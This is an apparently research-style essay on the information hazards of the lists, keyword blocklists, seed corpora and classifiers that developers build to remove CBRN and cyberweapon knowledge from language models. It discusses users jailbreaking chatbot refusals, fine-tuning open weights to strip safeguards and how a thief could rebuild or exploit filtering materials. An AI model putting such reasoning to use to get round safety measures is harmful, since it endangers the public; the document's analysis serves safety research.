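# Information hazards of lists of knowledge to remove from AI models

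## Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models and the materials this requires

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge from them, mostly knowledge that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or attack computer systems. Someone must first write a *target list*, which states the topics, facts or documents to remove. People then use the list to make keywords, example documents, labelled data, classifiers and test questions. The list and everything made from it are together called the *removal materials*. Because these materials gather in one place what an attacker would otherwise have to find and sort, they may be an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

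### Why refusals are not enough

Most safeguards work on a model's behaviour. Developers train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model keeps the knowledge, and users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusal. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, describe a small trial at MIT in which three groups of people without scientific training had an hour to ask chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Most answers came without a refusal. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them, and the third met none. The trial was a classroom exercise without detailed records, and developers have since replaced those chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how often refusals fail now. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from later research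 that removing a capability is extremely hard once a model has it.

Models with open weights, whose learned parameters anyone can download, make the problem worse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that determined attackers could fine-tune such a model (train it further on a smaller set of data) to bypass its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or withdraw access. Closed models are also a concern. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain CBRN weapons.

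Removal is appealing because a model cannot pass on what it never learned, but a model with internet access can still look it up. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post in favour of removal, treats models that can fetch the missing information online as a fairly distant prospect, yet OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models of August 2025 to use a browsing tool. Removal probably protects best when a model has no such access, or when the main difficulty is finding the right page.

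### Filtering, unlearning and classifiers

*Data filtering* means deleting documents from the training data before training a model. Developers usually do this with a *classifier*, a model trained on labelled examples to score text as hazardous or harmless, and drop every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more ordinary science. Rathi and Radford tested filtering on proxy knowledge, less dangerous knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind in research, because models as small as theirs give no usable signal on truly dangerous capabilities. They tried to keep medicine out of their models while preserving biology. When they filtered out whole documents, their largest model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead removed single tokens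 (words or pieces of words), it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes filtering as one extra layer of defence, since it cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

*Unlearning* changes a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The developer supplies a *forget set*, the documents the model should forget, and usually some text whose content it should keep. One family of methods runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. But the effect wears off quickly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also uses medicine as the proxy, measured how much medical text a model needs in fine-tuning before it predicts such text as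 well as an unfiltered model does. At about one billion parameters, a model with filtered training data needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book. Adding a standard unlearning method raised that to 150,000. The paper's own method, which alternates normal training with steps that suppress medicine, raised it to about 2.1 million. These are small models and a harmless subject, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guaranteeing forgetting and defining what to erase among the field's open problems.

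Classifiers can also screen what users type and what a model answers, without removing any of the model's knowledge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method in which a language model generates artificial training examples from a "constitution", a written definition of harmful content. Adding a second text that describes harmless content made the classifiers noticeably better. Real conversations are messier than artificial ones, however. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes flagged exchanges that turned out to be harmless talk about current events once a further tool had reviewed several of them together. Screening also works only where the developer runs the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the classifier out. It needs a written account of the dangerous subject just as much as filtering and unlearning do.

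### One removal from start to finish

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a removal at Anthropic that covers most of the steps.

Experts begin removing hazardous knowledge by writing a target list. They decide which topics or facts a model should not learn, and where to draw the line between these and the related science it should learn. Anthropic's version was a constitution for CBRN content. The process leaves a plain-language record of what specialists consider dangerous.

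The next requirement is a *seed corpus*, a set of example documents that defines what a filter or removal method should target. If experts select these from the literature, they create a small, pre-sorted library of hazardous text. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some. They produced new hazardous text by giving the hazardous questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test, to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet built to comply with every request. For contrast, they had Claude answer harmless chemistry and biology questions.

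Staff use the list and the examples to derive keywords and labels. The keywords form a *blocklist*, a list of words that flag a document for removal or closer review, and the labels mark each example as hazardous or harmless. This leaves a file of terms and a file of labeled examples. Chen and colleagues compiled a list of CBRN-related names and scored documents by how densely those names occurred. The filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* runs a blocklist first and passes the documents it catches to a classifier.

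The next step is to build a classifier that identifies the documents to remove. Chen and colleagues compared six designs using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed documents and false alarms. A large model working from the written constitution scored highest, at 0.96, but running it over the whole training corpus would have cost too much, so a small model that scored 0.94 classified most of the documents. Another design used a "canary" model trained on harmful CBRN documents. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document is probably hazardous. This process produces a detector for hazardous documents and, with the canary design, a language model that specialises in the hazardous subject. These tools can remain in use after the removal they were made for. OpenAI, for example, filtered the training data for gpt-oss by reusing the CBRN filters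 from GPT-4o, an earlier model.

Once the classifier is ready, the developer removes the documents that score too high from the training data and trains a model on the rest. Unless someone destroys the removed documents, they remain as a collection in which each has a hazard score, and some methods need that collection. Glarou and Jaggi removed the 20% of their corpus that ranked highest for medical content, then used documents from the top 5% as the signal for suppression. Their collection contained medical web pages, but a removal aimed at weapons would leave a collection of documents about weapons.

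Last, the developer tests the model. Chen and colleagues put the WMDP questions to paired models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so the margin over guessing shrank by a third, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. However, the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing to begin with, and the team left resistance to fine-tuning for later work. In a comparison of filters, adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit, and adding the large model that had scored 0.96 made the filter fail altogether, possibly because real documents differ from artificial ones. Testing leaves a set of questions with answers and a record of which knowledge survived.

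Outsiders see very little of how AI companies remove hazardous knowledge from their models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies reveal almost nothing about how they prepare training data, which she attributed to competition and fear of copyright claims rather than safety. Descriptions published since then still give little detail. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has one general sentence on removing illegal content and none on hazardous knowledge, though the form it follows does not cover hazardous knowledge.

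### What makes the materials hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), which describes several types, three of which matter here. A *data hazard* is specific data that creates risk, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates risk even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if these are already public.

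Removal materials can pose data, idea and attention hazards. A seed corpus may contain dangerous data, and one line in a topic outline may reveal an idea. But developers mostly filter text that was already circulating, so attention hazard fits best. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the most effective. Anyone who points to a promising subset shortens the search. Hiding the subset clumsily can also backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable.

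Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme of its own, a clear example of an attention hazard. They also doubt that anyone can draw up a list of purely harmful facts, because much biological information has both good and bad uses and no "bright lines" separate the purely harmful facts from the rest. How dangerous a fact is depends on what it adds to widely available information, which other necessary pieces are still missing, and who reads it. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. A sophisticated state probably knows the easy discoveries already, but if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

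Secrecy can also cause harm, in their account. In one of their cases, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they thought was a new toxin. This reduced the number of groups able to work on a countermeasure, and when other laboratories got samples, their results contradicted the original findings. A secret target list could contain similar mistakes, with few people able to notice them.

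### The proposal to list the most dangerous publications

Based on their afternoon session with the chatbots, Soice and colleagues recommend that experts in biotechnology and information security identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death, and that developers then remove these and related online material from their training data. By a preliminary estimate, removing under 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They accept that models would become less useful for research in the affected fields, but consider this a small drawback.

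Excluding the most relevant publications from training data is a sensible way to make models safer, and later filtering work has much the same aim. But it requires a list of those publications, and the danger of such a list is the very issue in question. Soice and colleagues estimate that the list would contain at most 1% of the biomedical literature, and experts would have judged every entry. They also argue that the chatbots of 2023 could not guide a novice to a pandemic mainly because the public does not know which agents could reliably cause one. If they are right, the hard part is credibly identifying such agents, and the list would provide some of that information. How much it would provide is uncertain, because experts can list only what has been published, and Soice and colleagues thought none of the candidates the chatbots named was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic.

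They considered this kind of risk for their own paper and judged that revealing the chatbots' weakness was tolerable, but they did not assess the list in the same way. *On excluding dangerous information from training* is worse in this respect, because it includes a sample of what a filter should catch to show that filtering offensive cybersecurity knowledge is feasible. That sample may add little, since any cybersecurity textbook covers similar material, but publishing a similar sample in biology could do more harm.

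The hazard of a list depends on what it adds to public knowledge, and for whom. It also depends on who may hold the list, because the experts who write it, the engineers who run the filter and the evaluators who test the model all need some part of the materials. Soice and colleagues hope that open-source communities will curate their data too, but sharing a list with a community that works in public effectively publishes it. Can developers share a list, or use one together without showing it to each other? If a developer keeps its list private, could an outsider still reconstruct it from the filter, the test questions or the gaps in the finished model?

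## How selecting and ranking published information creates a hazard

A target list can help an attacker even if every document on it is already public, because whoever wrote it has done the searching. The writer has also judged which documents matter, grouped items whose connection no single document shows, and drawn attention to a subject the attacker might have overlooked. Of these benefits to an attacker, only the saved search effort is easy to quantify.

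### How much searching a list saves

A simple measure is *lift*, the share of hazardous items on the list divided by their share in the whole collection:

*lift = (hazardous items on the list ÷ all items on the list) ÷ (hazardous items in the collection ÷ all items in the collection)*

A lift of 1 means that the list is no better than a random sample.

In a hypothetical collection of 10 million documents, 1,000 are hazardous. Someone who opens documents at random will find a hazardous one about once in 10,000 tries. A keyword filter flags 842,000 documents and catches 950 of the hazardous ones. A classifier flags 94,000 and catches 900. A group of experts lists 1,200 documents, 900 of which are hazardous.

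| | Documents flagged | Hazardous ones caught | Harmless ones caught | Documents to open per hazardous one | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 842,000 | 950 | 841,050 | 886 | about 11 |
| Classifier | 94,000 | 900 | 93,100 | 104 | about 96 |
| Expert list | 1,200 | 900 | 300 | 1.3 | 7,500 |

At five minutes per document, a reader with no help would need more than 800 hours to find one hazardous document. The reader would need about 74 hours with the keyword filter's output, about 9 hours with the classifier's, and about 7 minutes with the expert list.

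Lift also equals the share of the hazardous documents that the list catches, divided by the share of the whole collection that it flags. For the classifier this is 90% divided by 0.94%, which again gives about 96. Developers try to raise this ratio because a more precise list spares more harmless text, but a higher ratio also makes the list more dangerous if it leaks. In the example, using the expert list would remove only 300 harmless documents, but that list would also be by far the most useful one to steal. Soice and colleagues proposed removing under 1% of PubMed, and nearly all of the risk with it, which implies a lift of about 100 or more if one uses the share of risk removed instead of the share of hazardous documents caught.

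Lift is only a rough guide to danger. A list containing a single hazardous document and nothing else has the highest lift possible here, 10,000, but gives a thief just one document. Lift also measures improvement over reading at random, which attackers don't really do. Someone who can build a keyword filter as good as the developer's already finds one hazardous document in every 886, so the expert list improves that person's hit rate by a factor of about 665, rather than 7,500. For someone with a classifier as good as the developer's, the factor is about 78.

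The measure also treats all hazardous documents alike, which hides the effect of ranking. Suppose ten of the 900 hazardous documents on the expert list are much worse than the rest. If the list is unordered, a thief must read all 1,200 documents to be sure of finding those ten. If the experts put them at the top, the thief needs to read only the first ten. When only those ten count as hazardous, the unordered list has a lift of about 8,300, compared with a million for the first ten entries of the ranked list.

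### What expert judgement adds

*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on American secrecy rules that first appeared as an article in 1992, distinguishes gathering facts from selecting them. A clerk can gather public facts into a street directory or a table of road distances without understanding them. Selecting the reliable facts from a larger set, as the editors of a chemistry handbook do, requires knowledge of the subject, and the resulting compilation contains information that the separate facts did not. A target list clearly involves selection. The output of a keyword filter is more like the street directory, although someone had to choose the keywords.

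The chapter quotes US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that a compilation can add information even when its contents are unclassified. For example, it can show that the information is complete for its purpose, or that it represents an official evaluation. Both would be useful to an untrained attacker, who cannot tell a sound paper from a dead end and does not know when to stop looking.

Lewis and colleagues say that information is particularly hazardous if it can substitute for something an attacker lacks. An expert list substitutes for years of training in reading the literature. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a forum post on biological information hazards, add that biosecurity researchers are often better educated or more creative than most people who would misuse biology, and probably far outnumber them. If so, experts will pick out things that most attackers would have missed.

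Drawing attention to a topic can do harm even without listing any documents. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. An official list of knowledge too dangerous for AI models could send a similar signal, even to someone who saw only its headings.

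### When public facts become a secret

US classification rules address the same problem. Under section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal on their own. The association must also meet the order's usual standards, including a reasonable expectation that disclosure would damage national security. An earlier order used the same wording. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

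A list showing which publications together amount to a capability would probably qualify, but one that only saves an adversary time might not, because saving time is not, on a plain reading, an association or relationship. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned, so it would not apply to a list that an AI company wrote for its own use.

*Classification of Compilations of Information*, written under a still earlier order, argues for a narrower rule. If the items are unclassified, an adversary can gather them too, so classifying the collection costs money and makes people take secrecy less seriously without protecting anything. If the collection reveals a secret, officials should have classified at least one of the items earlier. The chapter considers an exception for compilations that took great effort to make, and mentions a guideline of 15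 person-years from the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. It rejects the exception because gathering alone requires no expertise. Under its rule, officials may still classify a compilation if an expert's own contribution to it is sensitive.

This argument depends heavily on who the adversary is. Under the chapter's rule, classifiers should assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and knows everything that is already public. A foreign intelligence service may come close to that, but an untrained person working alone does not, and weeks of dull searching may be enough to make them give up. So the rule seems sensible for states but too relaxed for the people AI developers mostly worry about.

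The chapter recounts two cases in which American courts reached different results on releasing lists of titles. In 1976 a federal court ordered the Department of Defense to release the unclassified titles of its research reports, although the department feared that the titles together would show trends in military research. In 1978 another court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its study titles, including the unclassified ones. The dates and order of the titles would have shown how the government reacted to events. The court did not rule out a later request for the same titles in scrambled order.

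A 1982 case concerned readiness ratings for the Army's 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's rating was unclassified, and the trial judge observed that different people could request the ratings one at a time. The appeals court disagreed and sided with the Army. In 1987 an appeals court accepted that a compilation of report entries could be classified, but sent the case back to determine how many of the entries were already in a catalogue that public libraries held. A good question about a removal list is likewise how many of its entries are already in public catalogues.

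Nobody has found a clear point at which a collection becomes sensitive. The chapter cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves unclear how to treat a list of 23, or of 499. A target list has the same difficulty, because it grows one entry at a time and no single entry makes it dangerous.

### The 2010 list of vital sites

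In February 2009 the US State Department sent its missions a secret cable asking them to update a list of foreign sites whose loss could critically affect the United States. WikiLeaks published the cable in December 2010. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. calls a WikiLeaks posting a hit list for al-Qaeda* (2010), the list named hundreds of potential targets in more than 60 countries, including pipelines, undersea cables, mines and vaccine factories. A State Department spokesman said that releasing it amounted to "giving a targeting list to groups like al-Qaeda". RFE/RL reported that Malcolm Rifkind, a former British defence and foreign secretary, made a similar complaint.

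Daily Maverick's *The ‘terrorist shopping list’* pointed out that most of this information was already public and that the sites had always been possible targets. In its view, the cable contributed a "stamp of approval". This is the kind of official evaluation described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, and it matters because an attacker choosing among thousands of factories would want to know which ones the US government considers essential.

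The list also revealed a pattern that one factory's entry could not have shown. The Inquirer's reporter concluded from the entries that the United States relied heavily on foreign vaccine makers, which an adviser at a biosecurity centre named as a particular vulnerability. However, several companies said that their entries were years out of date, so official approval did not guarantee accuracy, and every error lowers a list's lift.

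All of these judgements were predictions made in the days after the leak. The officials expected harm and the sceptics expected little, but neither side had any measure of how much easier the list would make planning an attack.

### The dispute over ranking viruses

DEEP VZN was a $125 million programme of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to look for unknown animal viruses that might infect people. In its call for applications, USAID asked for an assessment of each virus's potential to cause a pandemic, so that partners could decide which countermeasures to develop first. Critics feared that a published ranking would be just as useful to an attacker, particularly alongside the genetic sequences. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called such sequences potential "blueprints for an arsenal of plagues".

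His remark appears in U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, an article by a campaign group that opposes much of this research. The group obtained project documents that listed precautions, including a ban on ranking viruses by pandemic risk. An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, had published which viruses posed the greatest risk of infecting humans. The project seems to have given up ranking in response to the criticism, but it still planned to collect the viruses. This did not satisfy the critics, who also objected to publishing the sequences. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, did not think that classifying the results would make the work safer, and wanted the work stopped.

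Two White House officials privately advised USAID to close the programme in December 2021, two months after its launch. BMJ Group reported in September 2023 that USAID had told Senate staff that July that it was closing the programme because of "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Sceptics had also warned that the programme could start a pandemic by accident, so it is unclear whether the dispute over ranking ended it. According to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*, the programme had received about a tenth of its funding and had not begun field work. It never produced a ranking, so nobody found out whether one would have helped defenders more than attackers.

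It is also unclear how good a ranking would have been. Colin Carlson of Georgetown University credits PREDICT with helping scientists to classify the virus behind Covid-19 quickly, but he wrote that, for the viruses it found, the true potential to infect people is "almost impossible to assess". A ranking no better than chance has a lift of 1 and is useless to everyone. Both the fear of misuse and the hope of better vaccines depend on the ranking being fairly accurate.

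### The case that a list adds little

Governments already publish lists of dangerous biological agents so that laboratories and exporters can follow the rules. The US Select Agent list, which names the pathogens and toxins under special federal control, has long been public, as has the export control list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate such controls. A target list that repeated those names would reveal nothing that readers could not already look up. On this view, the authorities have already decided that the benefit of open lists outweighs the danger.

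Lists also help people who work on protection. USAID wanted its ranking to help others choose which countermeasures to develop. Lewis and colleagues describe an Australian experiment on an animal virus whose publication in 2001 started a long argument about security. Some experts thought that it had helped the field by showing that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompting work on new drugs. If the researchers had not published, attackers might have had the idea anyway, and defenders would have been less prepared.

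Secrecy also makes errors hard to correct. Crawford and colleagues complain that "Info hazard!" ends discussions by decree, because the reasons for silence may themselves be hazardous and so nobody can examine them. They mention a graduate student who, in 1972, told other students about an experiment that her laboratory was considering. Another scientist heard of it and warned her supervisor of dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through. Strict secrecy would have prevented that warning, and it would also prevent outside biologists from giving one about a secret target list.

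In 1956 a committee of retired senior officers, led by a former assistant secretary of defense, reviewed secrecy at the Department of Defense. It also objected on practical grounds to classifying compilations of unclassified data, citing this as an example of the department's attempt "to do the impossible", because the information was already outside its control.

Language models now make this objection more pressing. A model that has read most of the scientific literature might pick out and rank the hazardous part of it on request. If it did this as well as the experts, stealing their list would save an attacker perhaps an afternoon's work. Current safeguards do not reliably stop models from answering such requests. In BioTIER, a test of how models respond to biological prompts, one permissive model answered 379 of 398 restricted prompts. Suppose that a model lists 3,000 documents from the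 invented collection, of which 600 are hazardous. Its list has a lift of 2,000, so the expert list is less than four times better than one the attacker can get without stealing anything.

### How well the objections hold up

The argument from public lists holds for target lists that merely repeat them, so an outline naming only agents on the Select Agent list is probably not much of a hazard. But the public lists name agents, whereas a list for filtering may identify particular publications and what makes each one dangerous. Lewis and colleagues warn that it is easy to imagine hazardous work that falls outside the official categories. Experts writing a target list would try hard to include such work, so the entries that go beyond the public lists are likely to be the most sensitive.

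Defenders need lists, but not everyone has to have access to them. A vaccine developer can use a ranking that is shared only within a small group. However, restricting access may exclude someone who would have a useful idea or, as in the toxin case, spot a mistake, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. The complaint about secrecy is therefore the hardest to address. An AI developer can partly address it by publishing its criteria and how much text it removed from each field, but outsiders still could not check individual entries.

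The BioTIER result is limited evidence about compiling lists, because the models answered restricted prompts that other people had written and did not have to decide what to ask. An untrained attacker also has no good way to check a model's selection, but could trust a stolen list because experts chose its contents. A model that can find and rank the hazardous literature can probably explain it too, which would be a bigger problem for the removal effort than a leaked list. These arguments weaken as models improve, and the experts who were unimpressed by chatbots' suggestions in 2023 were judging systems that are now long out of date.

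Very few of the claims in this dispute are based on measurement. Researchers can calculate lift for any collection with reliable labels, and they have measured how accurately some filters sort text. The BioTIER figure is a count of answers. The cases of Japan and al-Qaeda are historical evidence that attention can encourage a weapons programme, though neither involved a list of documents. The claims that a stolen list would make an attack faster or more likely to succeed, and that secrecy would do more harm than it prevents, are arguments rather than measured results.

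Researchers could test part of this with a trial on a harmless stand-in subject. They could give novices the same public collection and the same task, let some use an expert list and others a search engine or a current AI model, and compare how long each group takes to find the documents that matter. The disputes over the cable and DEEP VZN did not involve such a trial. Without one, the size of the hazard is uncertain, and Lewis and colleagues advise caution under uncertainty because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. Among removal materials, that caution matters most for precise lists that go well beyond what governments already publish.

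## What topic outlines, keyword lists, document sets and classifiers each reveal

Removing knowledge from a model produces several kinds of material, and a thief would gain something different from each. A topic outline contains headings, while a seed corpus contains whole papers. A classifier can pick out hazardous documents in any collection, though it contains no readable text itself. The harm from a leak also depends on whether the thief could have rebuilt the material from public sources.

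Most of the public evidence comes from three projects that released some of their materials and withheld others. The WMDP benchmark, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, consists of multiple-choice questions and document sets for testing unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* built its filter from WMDP's biology papers. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether models refuse dangerous biological questions. WMDP and *Deep Ignorance* use proxies for dangerous knowledge, while BioTIER's narrowest set covers knowledge that SecureBio wants to keep out of models.

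### Topic outlines

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biology into three sets of themes. The narrowest, Catastrophe Avoidance, has 17 themes. The paper recommends removing this material from training data and having models refuse questions about it from everyone except researchers who are checking the filtering. The second set has 12 themes and covers research with legitimate uses that could also be misused, which verified scientists would be able to access. The remaining 24 themes cover ordinary biology and harmless questions close to the boundary, which models should always answer.

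The paper prints all 53 themes with a short description of each, so the headings of an expert target list are already public. The table shows which subjects specialists worry about most, including practical matters such as production and regulation as well as biology. This would help a reader decide where to look, but the table does not identify any particular publication. A determined reader could assemble much of it from government control lists, policy reports and histories of weapons programmes. The hard part would be knowing what to leave out, because many alarming subjects belong in the harmless set.

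More detailed outlines are more dangerous. A broad heading such as "virology" is harmless, but a line that identifies one mechanism and explains why it matters may be dangerous. Marshall and colleagues also wrote categories for particular mechanisms and methods under each theme, but the printed table leaves these categories out.

Language models have made topic outlines more useful to thieves. The constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* is much like a topic outline written in full sentences. A thief who had the constitution and a model that never refuses requests could generate the same kind of examples as the developer did. The quality of the examples would depend on the model, and an untrained thief could not judge it. Even so, a detailed constitution probably needs more protection than its length suggests.

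### Blocklists

*Deep Ignorance* built its blocklist from 15,231 biology papers that WMDP's experts had marked as proxy knowledge (the main text gives 24,453, the size of the whole collection, but the detailed appendix gives the lower figure). Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. A last filter removed terms too common in general biology by keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the marked papers, which left 6,178 terms.

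The filter flags any document that contains two or more blocklisted terms. In a test on papers from WMDP, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 42% of the papers it flagged were harmless. When the researchers added ordinary web pages to the test, 56% of the flagged documents were harmless. For the main phase of training, they removed every document the blocklist flagged, roughly 35 million of about 410 million (8.42%). If the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents there too, its lift was about 12, meaning that a flagged document was about 12 times as likely to be hazardous as one picked at random from the full set.

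Much of the list is everyday laboratory vocabulary. The paper prints a random sample of 100 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", and someone who stole the list would learn almost nothing from such terms. Rare technical names are more revealing because few papers contain them. For the same reason, Anthropic's list of CBRN-related names, which Chen and colleagues used to score documents, is probably more sensitive than a general vocabulary.

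Withholding a blocklist achieves little if its source documents are available. WMDP used keywords to keep hazardous topics out of its set of harmless biology papers. It did not release those keywords, as *Deep Ignorance* notes, but it did share the hazardous papers with registered users. *Deep Ignorance* used those papers and a freely available model to make its own blocklist, and published the prompts. Outsiders cannot check how closely the two lists match, but anyone who registers for the papers can now make a list that works about as well as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

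A leaked blocklist is more worrying if the developer has kept its seed corpus secret. Each term came from a document in the corpus, so the terms reveal part of it.

### Seed corpora

All the papers in WMDP's biology forget set come from PubMed, so a thief could find any one of them elsewhere, and the valuable part is the selection. According to *Deep Ignorance*, making WMDP's document sets and questions cost more than $200,000. The paper suggests that good training text may become the main bottleneck for someone trying to restore removed knowledge to a model, and that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. A collection of genuinely hazardous text may be much harder to make, because it takes rarer expertise. The paper acknowledges that the relationship between the effort of making such a collection and its effect is still poorly understood.

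One person would need more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to go through all 24,453 papers at five minutes each. A seed corpus of this size is therefore mainly useful to someone who can train a model on it or search it by computer. A few hundred papers on a narrower and more dangerous subject would also be useful to a human reader, so leaking a small seed corpus can be worse than leaking a large one.

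CAIS's download page, *WMDP Benchmark*, lists the questions, the forget sets for biology and cybersecurity, and three models that have undergone unlearning. Users must register to get the biology forget set. The page shows 565 recent downloads of it, compared with about 25,700 for the questions. Registration may deter some people, but far more researchers need the questions than the papers in the forget set, so the gap is poor evidence of how well registration works.

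WMDP also did not publish which paper each question came from. Someone with both the questions and the papers would have to match them up, which is a modest obstacle with a search tool. American classification rules protect such links for similar reasons.

### Removed documents

*Deep Ignorance* released its filtering code, models and mixes of training text. Most of that text comes from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. EleutherAI explained on its blog that it could be fairly open because the proxy knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* is "not unsafe in itself". The researchers still withheld the documents their filter had removed, "in an abundance of caution".

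If the source text is public, withholding the filtered documents does not keep their contents secret, because anyone who also has the filter can run it again and get the same documents. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost around $7,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The blocklist stage alone needs only ordinary processors. Withholding the documents forces someone who has the filter to spend that money and do some technical work. It may also stop a casual user who would download a ready-made file but would never run a filter.

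Keeping the filter private adds protection. The paper prints only a sample of 100 blocklist terms, and its list of released models does not include the classifier. Without the full blocklist and the classifier, a thief would have to register for WMDP's papers and build an imitation from the published instructions, which would be easy for a machine learning researcher but hard for most other people. The imitation would also filter somewhat differently from the original.

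The removed documents are less concentrated than the seed corpus. Fine-tuning on even the 80,000 highest-scoring documents taught a model less than fine-tuning on WMDP's papers did. The scores may be the most sensitive part of the collection, because someone who had the 35 million documents without them would still face a long search. Withholding the documents also prevents outsiders from counting how much harmless science the filter removed by mistake. They have only the paper's description of the kinds of text the filter tended to remove.

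Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the documents they remove may include licensed or private text that a thief could not get anywhere else. For these developers, keeping the collection secret could protect the text itself as well as the work of sorting it.

### Labelled training data

*Deep Ignorance* trained its classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Of these, 67,517 were labelled hazardous, but only 15,231 of those were original papers. Another 6,485 were web documents that Llama 3.3 had judged hazardous. The other 45,801, about two thirds of the hazardous examples, were versions of the papers that a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The researchers wanted this variety because a classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in a different form.

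A list of papers is of limited use to a thief who cannot understand them, but a lecture rewritten from a paper explains some of the material. The small model that did the rewriting may also have made mistakes, which an untrained reader would not notice.

Chen and colleagues had Claude write hazardous examples by answering WMDP's questions. The answers are probably not very dangerous, because the questions concern proxy knowledge. A developer that did the same with questions about its real targets would create hazardous text that exists nowhere else. Theft of that text can be worse than theft of the target list, because the thief no longer has to find the sources or work out how they fit together.

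The harmful examples used to train the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* presumably resemble dangerous requests and replies, since the classifiers screen both. If the replies are accurate, anyone who stole the examples would have answers to the questions the developer considers most dangerous.

A classifier needs training text that resembles what it is meant to detect, but inaccurate text may work nearly as well as accurate text. Developers could therefore make the training data safer by deliberately adding errors. The classifier might then work less well on real documents, as may have happened with one of Chen and colleagues' filters. Developers would need to test it on genuine examples, which are also hazardous.

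Both of Anthropic's publications describe how the company generated its examples, and Chen and colleagues also give accuracy scores for their classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* found less detail in frontier developers' earlier accounts of filtering, including one of Anthropic's own. O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic's results were similar. Publishing a method and its scores allows this kind of comparison without releasing any of the generated text.

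### Classifiers

The main danger of a stolen classifier is that the thief could use it for its original purpose, finding hazardous documents. It can score documents that nobody has reviewed, including ones published after the theft. It therefore saves the thief the labour of expert labelling and stays useful for longer than an expert list, which covers only documents that the experts considered. Nobody can read hazardous facts directly from the classifier's weights, although attackers may be able to recover some of its training data.

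Developers who fear missing hazardous documents will set a classifier's threshold low, but a thief who stole the classifier could look only at the documents with the highest scores. In the final phase of training, which used a higher proportion of scientific text, *Deep Ignorance* used a classifier to review the documents that the blocklist had flagged. A document was removed if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold removed 4.96% of the documents, many of them presumably harmless. In another version, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%.

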